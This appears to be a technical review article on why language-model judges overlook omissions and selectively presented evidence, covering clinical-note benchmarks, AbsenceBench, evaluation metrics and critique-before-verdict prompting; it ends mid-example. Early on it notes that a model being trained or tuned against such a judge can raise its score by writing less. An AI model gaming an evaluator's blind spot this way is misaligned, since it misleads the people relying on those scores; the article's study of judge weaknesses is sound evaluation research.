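# Prompting and reasoning methods for making model judges notice omitted and selected evidence

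## Model judges, omissions and selected evidence

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or approve texts. It reads a text, often alongside a source or a set of instructions, and returns a verdict, such as a mark out of ten, a preference between two answers, or a label like "pass". Many judges also write a critique giving reasons for the verdict. The critique and the verdict may not match, and later steps, such as a ranking, a training update or a decision to publish, normally use only the verdict.

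Model judges have spread because human readers are slow and expensive. On benchmarks, they grade open-ended answers that have no exact answer key. In training, developers can use a judge's score as the reward a model learns to increase, or have a judge decide which claims a model learns from. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested this filtering of claims with two small open models as judges. The judges rarely accepted a lie, but they also rejected every true claim that came without a source.

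The other large use is quality control. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two models labelled every claim in a machine-written dataset as true, false or lacking enough information. For 16% of the claims, at least one model chose a label other than "true". In medicine, companies sell "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check on these notes as a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

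### Omissions and commission errors

A commission error is false, altered or unsupported content in a text. An omission is relevant content that a text should contain but does not. Clinical notes can have both. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes made commission errors by describing a physical examination in notes for telephone consultations, where no such examination was possible. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, that is an omission.

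That definition depends heavily on the word "should". Reiter points out in *Dont ignore omissions!* that most generated texts are summaries, which leave out much of their input on purpose. A checker can look for false statements by taking the text's claims one at a time, but to look for omissions it must first work out what the reader needed to be told, which requires knowledge of the field.

Researchers have paid far more attention to invented content, usually called "hallucination", than to omissions. Reiter searched the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language technology. At one, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission"; at the other, the counts were 64 and 1. Yet in three human audits of scribe notes cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

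Some errors fall between omission and commission. *FACTWASH* (2026) concerns software that rewrites what it reads into short "memories" for later use and drops hedges such as "rumor has it". Dropping the hedge is an omission, but it leaves a flat assertion that misleads like a commission error. When the experimenters asked a model judge whether each memory would mislead a later reader, it missed fourteen of the twenty real rewrites that a human labeller had flagged. In its explanations for the misses, the judge wrote that the memory captured the "core fact".

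A judge that catches commission errors but overlooks omissions does harm beyond misjudging single texts. Each added statement is another chance for a commission error, so a model in training, or a company tuning its product against the judge, can raise its score by writing less.

### A seller with ten tests

A reader can fail to notice that something is missing, or fail to allow for how someone chose the evidence shown. The second mistake is called selection neglect, which means treating chosen evidence as if it were a full or random sample. "Credulous inference" covers both mistakes, since in both the reader draws conclusions from the evidence shown without allowing for what is missing. We should distinguish them because fixing one may not fix the other.

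A product is good or bad with equal odds. A good one passes any given test 80% of the time, a bad one 50%. A seller presents three passes. If these were three tests picked at random, the chance of seeing three passes would be

- for a good product, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- for a bad product, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The equal starting odds cancel, so the probability that the product is good is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 80%.

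Now suppose that the seller ran ten tests and shows exactly three passes whenever there were at least three. A bad product gets only 0, 1 or 2 passes with probability (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024, or about 0.055, so the buyer sees three passes with probability 0.945. A good product gets fewer than three with probability of about 0.00008, so the buyer sees three passes 99.99% of the time. Given three passes, the probability that the product is good is 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9453), or about 51%, barely above the 50% the buyer started with.

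How much they are worth depends entirely on a number that appears nowhere in the display:

| Tests the seller ran | Chance of three passes to show, good product | Same, bad product | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.945 | 51% |

A buyer who notices that seven results are missing will still wrongly arrive at 80% if they treat the three visible tests as a random draw, because the seven unknown results then drop out of the calculation. The answer changes when the buyer accounts for the seller's rule for choosing which results to show. That rule also makes silence informative, because a seller who ran ten tests and cannot show three passes has a good product in only about one in 700 cases.

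A model judge is usually in a worse position than the buyer. If it had the full record of ten tests, it could compare that record with the seller's summary and find what the summary omits. Without the record, it has to reason about the seller, and the text it sees is the same whether the seller ran three tests or ten. The right correction therefore depends on facts outside the text, and a judge that merely lowers its trust in the summary cannot tell 65% from 51%.

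A related failure shares some of the vocabulary but belongs to neither group, because the judge has all the evidence and does the selecting itself. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges fact-checking evidence that both supported and contradicted a claim, along with a label for such conflicting evidence. On 150 such claims, four judges still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases.

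Tests of model judges mostly concern omissions. There is little evidence on how judges handle selected evidence, and the nearest direct result concerns duplication. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave judges several copies of the same report, and the copies moved their verdicts from "Unsure" to "True". When the claims were about invented people, and the reports were the judges' main evidence, they accepted lies at nearly the same rate as truths. Judges that count one report several times are ignoring how the evidence arose, which makes it more likely that they also ignore how evidence was selected, but the paper did not measure this.

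### The same mistakes in people

Consumer psychologists call the human version of the first mistake omission neglect, or insensitivity to missing information. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) summarises a 1992 experiment in which people read either a few or many good points about a camera. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about as highly, and about as confidently, after reading a few points as after reading many. Their judgments became more moderate only when the experimenters made them aware that important information was missing.

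The 2003 paper looked for the cause. Its 171 students each read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered matters such as cornering and frame strength, and the other covered matters such as gears and warranty. The experimenters then took the description away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, the students named 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four in the set they had not seen. The description had shaped the students' criteria for judging the bicycle. The difference was not reliable among students who knew a lot about bicycles, but there were only 18 of them. Readers who thought about their criteria before they saw the product were also less prone to the error.

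According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), people can neglect omissions either because they treat a partial description as complete or because they assume that the missing features resemble the ones they can see. Language models are somewhat sensitive to the amount of evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a partial set of correct evidence raised models' confidence slightly, and less than the full set did, as one would want. However, no interested party chose the subset in that experiment.

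*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an economics experiment on selected evidence. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money by estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source then revealed every remaining number on the guessed side of 100, and added others only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

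In one task, the first number was 150 and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Participants answered 119 on average. A control group that saw the two hidden numbers as 70s answered 110.

Over all eight tasks, selection moved people's answers on average roughly 40% to 60% of the way from the correct answer to the naive one. The typical answers of 60% of participants reflected either full correction for selection or none, with many people in each group. Feedback on six practice tasks brought no improvement. An on-screen reminder of the numbers people could not see cut the neglect by about half, so Enke concludes that the hidden numbers had never come to mind for many participants. The other half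 remained even though participants knew the selection rule exactly.

A machine did the selecting in that experiment, but in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a person with a stake in the outcome did it. In theory, senders in such a game gain nothing by staying silent. The sender with the best news reveals it, so receivers infer that a silent sender has something worse. The sender with the next-best news then gains by revealing it too, and so on down to the worst. In practice, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback. Barron, Huck and Jehiel's *Everyday Econometricians* (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players learn from other people's outcomes, and the neglect grew worse when those other people were more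 sophisticated.

Model judges handle omissions only loosely as people do, which is weak evidence that models simply picked up a human habit. In a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, whereas model judges do not.

### Why absence is hard for a language model

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the difficulty most clearly, with a task that requires no judgement. It took poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, a software site, and deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers. It then gave a model both versions and asked it to list what was missing, which a simple program can do perfectly. The 4,302 tasks averaged only about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, which is short by current standards.

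For comparison, they tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter that had been inserted into poems and code changes at the same rate. The score was F1, which falls both when a model misses a changed line and when it names an unchanged one.

| Model | Deleted lines, poetry | Deleted lines, code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 31.3% |
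| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 29.0% |

All three models scored nearly 99.5% on insertions in poetry and at least 86.2% on insertions in code changes. Fu and colleagues found an average drop of 56.9% from insertions to deletions. Their models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to find the one fact missing from a report.

They propose that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) draws on its input. At each step the model forms a query and compares it with a key for every token in the text. The better the match, the more that token contributes. An inserted line about wizards has keys that stand out, but a deleted line has no keys in the shortened version. To discover the deletion, the model has to search the shortened version for each line of the original and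 detect that one is missing, with nothing in the text to mark the gap.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each removed line with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underlines. Across the two placeholders and three models, scores rose by an average of 35.7% in relative terms. With the "missing line" placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

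This supports the attention account but doesn't settle it, because a placeholder also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would help under almost any explanation of the difficulty. GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 52.1% with every gap marked, so some of its difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the need to match up two long texts.

The models date from early 2025, and their scores are now outdated. Later studies have found the same asymmetry in tasks closer to judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that model reviewers were much better at catching wrong entries in an answer key than at noticing deleted ones, and Fox and colleagues found that judges performed near chance at detecting omissions from clinical notes.

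A judge cannot rely on placeholders, because someone would have to know where the gaps are to insert them, and finding the gaps is the judge's task. That task is also harder than the benchmark's. A clinical note rewords and reorders the conversation it records and rightly leaves much of it out, so a judge cannot compare the two line by line. A judge reading a seller's three test results may have no source to compare them with.

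### Five kinds of remedy

The remaining methods change how the judge is prompted or how long it reasons. The simplest has the judge write a critique before it gives a verdict, in the hope that the critique will shape the score. A more specific prompt asks the judge how someone chose the evidence it sees. Another has the judge argue against the conclusion it leans towards, which may lead it to consider evidence it wasn't shown. The judge can also work through a list of the source's facts or of written criteria, answering whether the text covers each item. Finally, a reasoning model can reason at length before it answers, which gives it room to search for gaps that a quick reading would miss.

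## How to tell whether a judge has improved

A judge has improved only if its verdicts separate flawed texts from intact ones better than before. A remedy may instead lead the judge to discuss missing evidence more in its critiques while giving the same scores, or lower its threshold so that it flags more texts, both flawed and intact.

A judge's critique can be right even when its verdict is wrong, because the judge may identify a conflict in the evidence that its verdict doesn't reflect. Xu tested judges that had declared a claim supported or refuted when the evidence pointed both ways, asking them in a new conversation whether the evidence was two-sided. The two judges that passed Xu's validity checks detected the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had misjudged. They reported a conflict less than 12% of the time when a one-sided verdict had been correct.

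A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the missing item was a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen according to the clinician, and a mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, according to the judge.

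### Measuring separation

Suppose a tester has some flawed texts and some intact ones, and the judge flags the texts it thinks are flawed. Two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = flawed texts flagged / all flawed texts
- false-alarm rate = intact texts flagged / all intact texts

If both rates rise, the judge may simply have become stricter. To find out, the tester needs a measure that does not depend on how strict the judge is.

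Paired discrimination is one such measure. It requires twins, meaning two versions of a text that differ only in the flaw:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the flawed text scores lower + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

When ties count as half, a judge that gives every text eight out of ten gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Counting ties this way also keeps broken ties from looking like a large improvement. Fox and colleagues had one judge score clinical notes once, then eight times with the scores averaged. The share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower rose from 27% to 43%, but averaging had mostly broken ties, which fell from 63% of pairs to 41%, and in some of those pairs the flawed note then scored higher. With ties counted as half, the judge improved less, from 0.585 to 0.634.

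In real use, a text has no twin to compare it with. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection against false alarms, applies the same formula to every combination of a flawed text and an intact one, whether or not they are twins. It can be much lower than paired discrimination. Suppose a judge gives a simple consultation's intact note 9 and its flawed twin 8, and gives a complex consultation's intact note 6 and its flawed twin 5. It orders both pairs correctly, so its paired discrimination is 1. But it scores the flawed simple note above the intact complex one, so it orders only three of the four combinations correctly and its AUC is 0.75. Any cut-off that catches both flawed notes also flags the intact complex one.

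For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUC reduces to

AUC = ½ + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

so a judge that flags 40% of flawed texts and 32% of intact ones has an AUC of 0.54.

### Why agreement, recall and F1 can mislead

Agreement is the share of texts on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. If 5% of texts are flawed, a judge that passes every text agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

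A judge's threshold can also shift while its agreement barely changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to hard exam questions, with the correct answers in front of them. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and detailed prompts barely changed it. The same prompts cut leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it passes a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. A judge with that accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600, so the shift amounts to only about six answers.

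Correlation with reference scores has a different weakness, which is that it can overstate how well a judge chooses between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, where it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Similarly, a judge's scores could correlate well with clinicians' scores because it rates notes of simple consultations higher, even if it notices no omissions.

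Recall is another name for the detection rate, and a judge can reach 100% by flagging everything. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are flawed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This offers little protection when most texts are flawed. In the larger of the two datasets that DeLucia and colleagues used, 77% of answers were incomplete. A judge that flagged every answer without reading it would have a precision of 0.77, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.87. The best F1 among their judges was 0.83, excluding a checklist method whose scores they discount as circular. In their smaller dataset, where 34% of answers were incomplete, one judge flagged nearly every answer. Its F1 was 0.51, close to the best of 0.52, but its AUC was 0.50.

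A fuller prompt, with ten worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information, raised the F1 of one judge, Llama 3.3-70B, from 0.42 to 0.75 on the larger dataset and its recall from 0.27 to 0.68. Those gains overstate the improvement, because the AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64 and the published precision figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 9% to about 47%. The best AUC across all the judges tested was 0.66, again excluding the circular method. To catch 90% of incomplete answers with such judges, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

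### A threshold shift on texts with no omissions

The clearest demonstration comes from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts labelled by physicians. Each text is either correct or contains one error that replaces right content with wrong content, so the set has no omissions to find. Fox and colleagues judged 156 texts with errors and 144 without, using two prompts that were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete.

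| | Without "and complete" | With "and complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with an error flagged | 137 of 156 (87.8%) | 151 of 156 (96.8%) |
| Correct texts flagged | 76 of 144 (52.8%) | 105 of 144 (72.9%) |

The added words led the judge to flag 14 more flawed texts, but also 29 more correct ones. The rise in detection was statistically significant, so a tester who looked only at detection would have called the new prompt an improvement. The AUCs of the two prompts were 0.800 and 0.811. At cut-offs that allowed 10% false alarms, both prompts detected the same share of errors to three decimal places.

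Instructions can greatly change a judge's threshold. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models review 1,295 suspected errors in clinical notes. With the same model, evidence and settings, the models upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The experiment did not measure which instruction better separated real errors from false ones.

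A threshold shift can still be useful. Under one of DeLucia and colleagues' simpler prompts, Llama flagged only 4% of incomplete answers, which is too lax for any purpose. But if a judge gives scores, its user can make it stricter by moving the cut-off instead of changing the prompt. The shift does not improve the judge's poor trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms.

### A benchmark of notes with known gaps

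To measure how well a judge distinguishes texts with omissions from texts without them, a tester needs pairs of texts in which one is known to lack something the other contains. Fox and colleagues built 500 such pairs of clinical notes and released them in August 2026. The notes are based on British consultations between clinicians and actors, simulated American consultations, and scenarios that the team wrote.

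Clinicians' own notes were too unreliable to use as the answer key. A model checked 98 of them against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. These averages are high even allowing for the strictness of the audit and the deliberate brevity of the British notes.

Instead, they built the answer key from the transcripts. A model read each transcript without seeing any note and listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, for trivia and important gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. They tested this procedure on consultations that already had human-written fact lists, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts. Because its lists were longer than the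 human ones (42.4 facts per consultation against 24.1), they considered only core facts for deletion.

A model then corrected the clinician's note against the transcript and the fact list to produce the intact twin. Of the 98 corrected notes, 17 still failed the strictest check, and the team kept and logged them.

Facts were hard to delete from the clinical notes because about a third of them appeared in more than one place. After each deletion, models from two families checked that the fact was gone, that nothing else had been removed and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed these checks.

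Each omission carries a grade for how much of the fact survives:

- complete removal: the note no longer contains the fact anywhere
- fragment trace: part of the statement, or a neighbouring phrase, remains
- restatement trace: the main statement is gone, but a second full mention remains elsewhere, usually under another heading

Each omission also has a severity grade. A critical omission, such as a missing drug allergy, could change the patient's care or create a safety risk. A supporting omission weakens the record but is unlikely to change what happens next, and a peripheral one has no plausible clinical consequence. Without written definitions, two models grading the same details agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric and graders from two model families, kappa was 0.66. Where the graders differed, the team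 took the lower grade.

The main results use 495 pairs. In 293 of them, the flawed note has an omission: 150 complete removals, 86 fragment traces and 57 restatement traces. The other 202 contain added or altered content and serve as a comparison. There are 112 intact twins, one per consultation. Before optimising any prompts, the team set aside 151 of the pairs, from 47 consultations, to test remedies on notes not used in optimisation.

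### How eight simple judges did

Fox and colleagues then tested eight judges, one for each combination of three design choices. All eight used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning before the answer. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes or no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

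| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms | AUC, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
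| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

Paired discrimination ranges from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The yes/no judges that check completeness look better if you consider only the detection column, but they also flagged about a third of the intact notes. None of the scoring judges flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than intact ones.

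The best judge, in the last row, scored 0.690 on complete removals, 0.607 on fragment traces, and 0.526, near chance, when a restatement survived. It scored 0.683 on critical omissions and 0.568 on peripheral ones. Reasonably ignoring trivial omissions may therefore explain part of its weakness, but not all of it.

On the MEDEC texts, which physicians outside the project labeled, the same judge had an AUC of 0.811. This supports the high figures for commission errors, but there is no comparable check on the omission figures. Two of the designs also ran on a Gemini model, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better of the two designs detected about 20% of omissions with false alarms under 4%, so the usefulness of a simple judge on a single note depends on the model. But Gemini would not run without reasoning, so the comparison changed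 both the model and the use of reasoning.

The benchmark covers one field, and its standard is stricter than good practice, which allows a concise note to leave out some of what was said. Each flawed note has one planted error, while real notes tend to have several. When the team ran their two strongest methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, using cut-offs set on the benchmark, false alarms rose seven- to eightfold. Absolute rates from the benchmark are a poor guide to performance on real notes, and it is safer to compare judges on the same pairs.

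The pairs with added or altered content also come from an earlier round of construction than most of the omissions. This probably doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the best judge's gap widened from 0.305 to 0.329 with only the newer omissions included.

The team also has a commercial interest, since they work for Composo, which builds evaluation tools. One of the remedies they recommend is their own design, and the physician who validated the judges' output is also an author. The team released the pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check the results. DeLucia and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University independently found that judges performed at or slightly above chance on a different medical task, which makes the baseline easier to believe.

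### What a test of selection neglect needs

A test for selection neglect must keep the shown evidence the same while changing the rule that selected it, and the judge's verdict should change in response. A benchmark made by deleting evidence from texts cannot measure selection neglect, because the flawed text and the intact version show different evidence.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks the middle of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens the left door. If the car is behind the right door, the host had to open the left one. If it is behind the middle door, the host would have opened the left one only half the time. The right door is therefore twice as likely as the middle one to hide the car, and switching wins with probability 2/3. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) discusses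 a variant in which the host slips on a banana peel and knocks the left door open, revealing no car. The contestant sees the same open door as before, but the accident was equally likely whether the car was behind the middle door or the right one, so switching now wins with probability 1/2.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models a listener who ignores how a debater selected the evidence. The listener gives each possible answer a score s and believes it with probability proportional to e^s. Whenever a debater presents evidence for an answer, the listener adds a fixed amount to that answer's score. Adding 1 multiplies the answer's odds by e, or about 2.7. The same evidence therefore produces the same belief, however the debater chose it.

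Language models have almost certainly met the door puzzle in training, so a test needs fresh material. The seller with three passes to show would do, with the same pass rates of 80% and 50% as before:

| What the judge learns about the selection | Correct probability that the product is good |
|---|---|
| The seller ran three tests and shows all of them | 80% |
| The seller ran ten and drew three at random before seeing any results | 80% |
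| The seller ran ten and shows three passes whenever there are at least three | 51% |
| The seller ran ten, and a rival chose which three to show, putting any failures first | 99% |

In the last case the rival would have shown any failure, so all ten tests must have been passes. The likelihoods are 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, which gives 99%.

A judge that ignores selection answers 80% in every row. The random-draw and rival rows expose a threshold shift. A judge whose threshold has merely shifted will mark the product down whenever the prompt mentions unseen tests, even when the three shown are a fair sample or the selection makes them more convincing. Comparing only the first and third rows would make such a judge appear to account for selection.

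The size of the movement matters as well. A judge that answers 80% for the random draw and 65% for the seller's pick has moved 15 of the 29 points it should have, about half the correction. Many judges give scores instead of probabilities, so a tester can check only the direction of the movement. The seller's pick should score below the random draw, and the random draw should tie with the full set of three.

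Since judges seldom learn the selection rule in practice, a test could also withhold it and vary only who presents the evidence. The correct answer would then depend on assumptions about the presenter, so the tester could again check only the direction in which the judge's answer changes, not the size of the change.

No published study appears to have run such a test on model judges. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), which is close in subject, varied how AI research agents choose documents and when they stop reading, over 4,800 runs. But those changes also altered which documents the agents opened, so a different conclusion could result from different evidence alone, without any reasoning about selection.

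*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) comes closer in method. Its judges used a record to check texts, and they missed faults that fell in the record's gaps. Some versions of the prompt warned them that the record was incomplete. With that warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed, though its result was not statistically significant. But false alarms from all three also rose back to about the level of judges that had only the texts. The three judges seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether, when they needed to weigh it item by item. A fourth judge, Gemma, barely responded to the warning and caught at most 5 of the 24 faults. No interested party created the gaps in this record, so the experiment bears on selected evidence only by analogy.

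## Writing the critique before the verdict

A judge told to write its critique first might point out that a clinical note omits the patient's penicillin allergy, and score the note 5 instead of the 8 it would otherwise have given.

A critique can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. An earlier critique is therefore part of the model's input when it reaches the verdict, while a later one can only explain a verdict already given.

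Writing the critique before the verdict helps with omissions only if the judge names the missing evidence in the critique and accounts for it in the verdict. The order alone doesn't make the judge look for omissions, and judges sometimes name a flaw without accounting for it in the score.

### How the practice spread

Early prompts for model judges asked for the verdict first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) argued that an explanation written afterwards gives the verdict no support, and proposed a template that puts the evidence first. The paper aimed to fix position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and did not address missed content.

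Other evidence from the time showed little benefit. A month earlier, *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was slightly worse at scoring texts when it gave reasons first. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) recommended always asking for an explanation, but found no significant difference between asking for it before or after the score. *Which is better?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) asked two open models to add a rationale to their scores for news summaries. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.347 to 0.351 for one model and fell from 0.447 to 0.422 for the other.

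*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) favoured giving reasons before the score because the evaluations were more comprehensive. It also found that the order could change some models' score distributions even when the reasons were similar. A threshold shift would look similar, with the judge making the same observations but scoring them differently.

### Three orders compared

The fullest comparison is *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which judges marked answers to open questions in medicine and science. Each question has its own list of criteria, such as mentioning the side effects of iron supplements. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns a verdict of true or false. Depending on the prompt, the judge writes a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all.

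The two judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each judged answers from two small models in training, in two fields, which made eight settings. The gold labels were the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and no human labelled the answers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against the gold labels | Verdict first was highest of the three in 5 of 8 settings |
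| Share of critiques that support their verdict | Verdict first beat critique first in 7 of 8 |
| Same verdict when asked five times | Verdict only was highest |
| Same verdict under strict, neutral and lenient instructions | Verdict first was highest in 7 of 8 |

The close agreement between critique and verdict in the second row doesn't show that the critique's reasons led to the verdict. A judge that has already reached a verdict can write a critique to match it.

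Besides overall accuracy, the order affects which criteria the judge gets right, and this matters for omissions. Judges that gave the verdict first accepted more of the criteria that the answers met but rejected fewer of those the answers did not meet, so critique first is the stricter order. Many unmet criteria concern content that the answer should have contained but omitted. But other criteria describe faults, such as being too wordy, and Zhang and colleagues reverse the labels for those, so their "unmet" group includes both missing content and faults that are present.

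Writing the critique first makes a judge stricter, but not necessarily better. It raises both the detection rate (the share of unmet criteria rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of met criteria rejected), so separation improves only if detection rises by more. Higher accuracy with the verdict first doesn't show that this order separates better, because accuracy also depends on the share of criteria that are met. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of met criteria and rejects 80% of unmet ones, while a more lenient judge accepts 90% and rejects 65%. The stricter judge separates the two groups better, by 60 percentage points against 55, but the lenient judge is more accurate when over 60% of the criteria are met.

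| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Accuracy when 140 of 200 criteria are met | 80% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy when 60 of 200 criteria are met | 80% | 72.5% |

The lenient judge is slightly worse at separating met criteria from unmet ones, yet it is more accurate when most criteria are met. Zhang and colleagues describe a shift towards positive judgments, which a change in threshold would produce. They report no summary measure that is independent of the threshold, so separation may also have improved or worsened.

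Their training results offer a better clue. They used each judge's verdicts as rewards for the two small models, then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained models' answers. The training method samples eight answers to a question and compares their rewards, so adding the same amount to all eight rewards would not affect training. If one order of critique and verdict trains better models, the judge probably ranked the answers better in that order.

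When the small judge wrote its verdict first, the trained model was the best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. On one science test, it scored 0.346, compared with 0.302 when the judge wrote the critique first. Critique first left fewer ties among the eight rewards, but the extra distinctions were apparently not useful. With the larger judge, verdict first was best or tied for best in only four of eight comparisons. Its scores were within 0.017 of those for critique first, and sometimes lower.

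I would not rely heavily on this evidence. GPT-OSS-120B supplied one of the three votes behind the gold labels, checked whether critiques matched verdicts, and graded the trained models, so any blind spot it has would affect all three. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both judge and learner, writing the verdict first scored higher than writing the critique first on three of four test sets, by 0.009 or less, and lower on the fourth, by 0.035.

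Zhang and colleagues also varied the form of the verdict and the number of criteria per call. Scoring from 0 to 10 was not consistently more accurate than answering true or false. Asking about all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the small judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Giving the verdict before the critique also led to more lenient judgments, but these were often more accurate.

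### Why reasoning first narrows the scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured separation more directly. They gave four judges pairs of answers where the better one was known, 2,985 pairs from one benchmark and 1,132 from another. Their accuracy measure works like paired discrimination and counts a tie as half.

They also compared two ways of reading a score. Just before a judge writes a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Most users see only the score it writes, which is normally the most likely one. If the probabilities are available, a user can instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This preserves small differences that are lost when only the most likely score is used.

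A critique can destroy those differences. Suppose a judge might write either of two critiques of a clinical note. After "complete" it gives 8, and after "something is missing" it gives 6. For an intact note, the probability of "complete" is 0.9. For the flawed twin it is 0.7, because the omission has left only a weak trace. If the judge scores without a critique, and its probabilities reflect the same odds, the mean scores are

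- intact note: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8
- flawed note: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4

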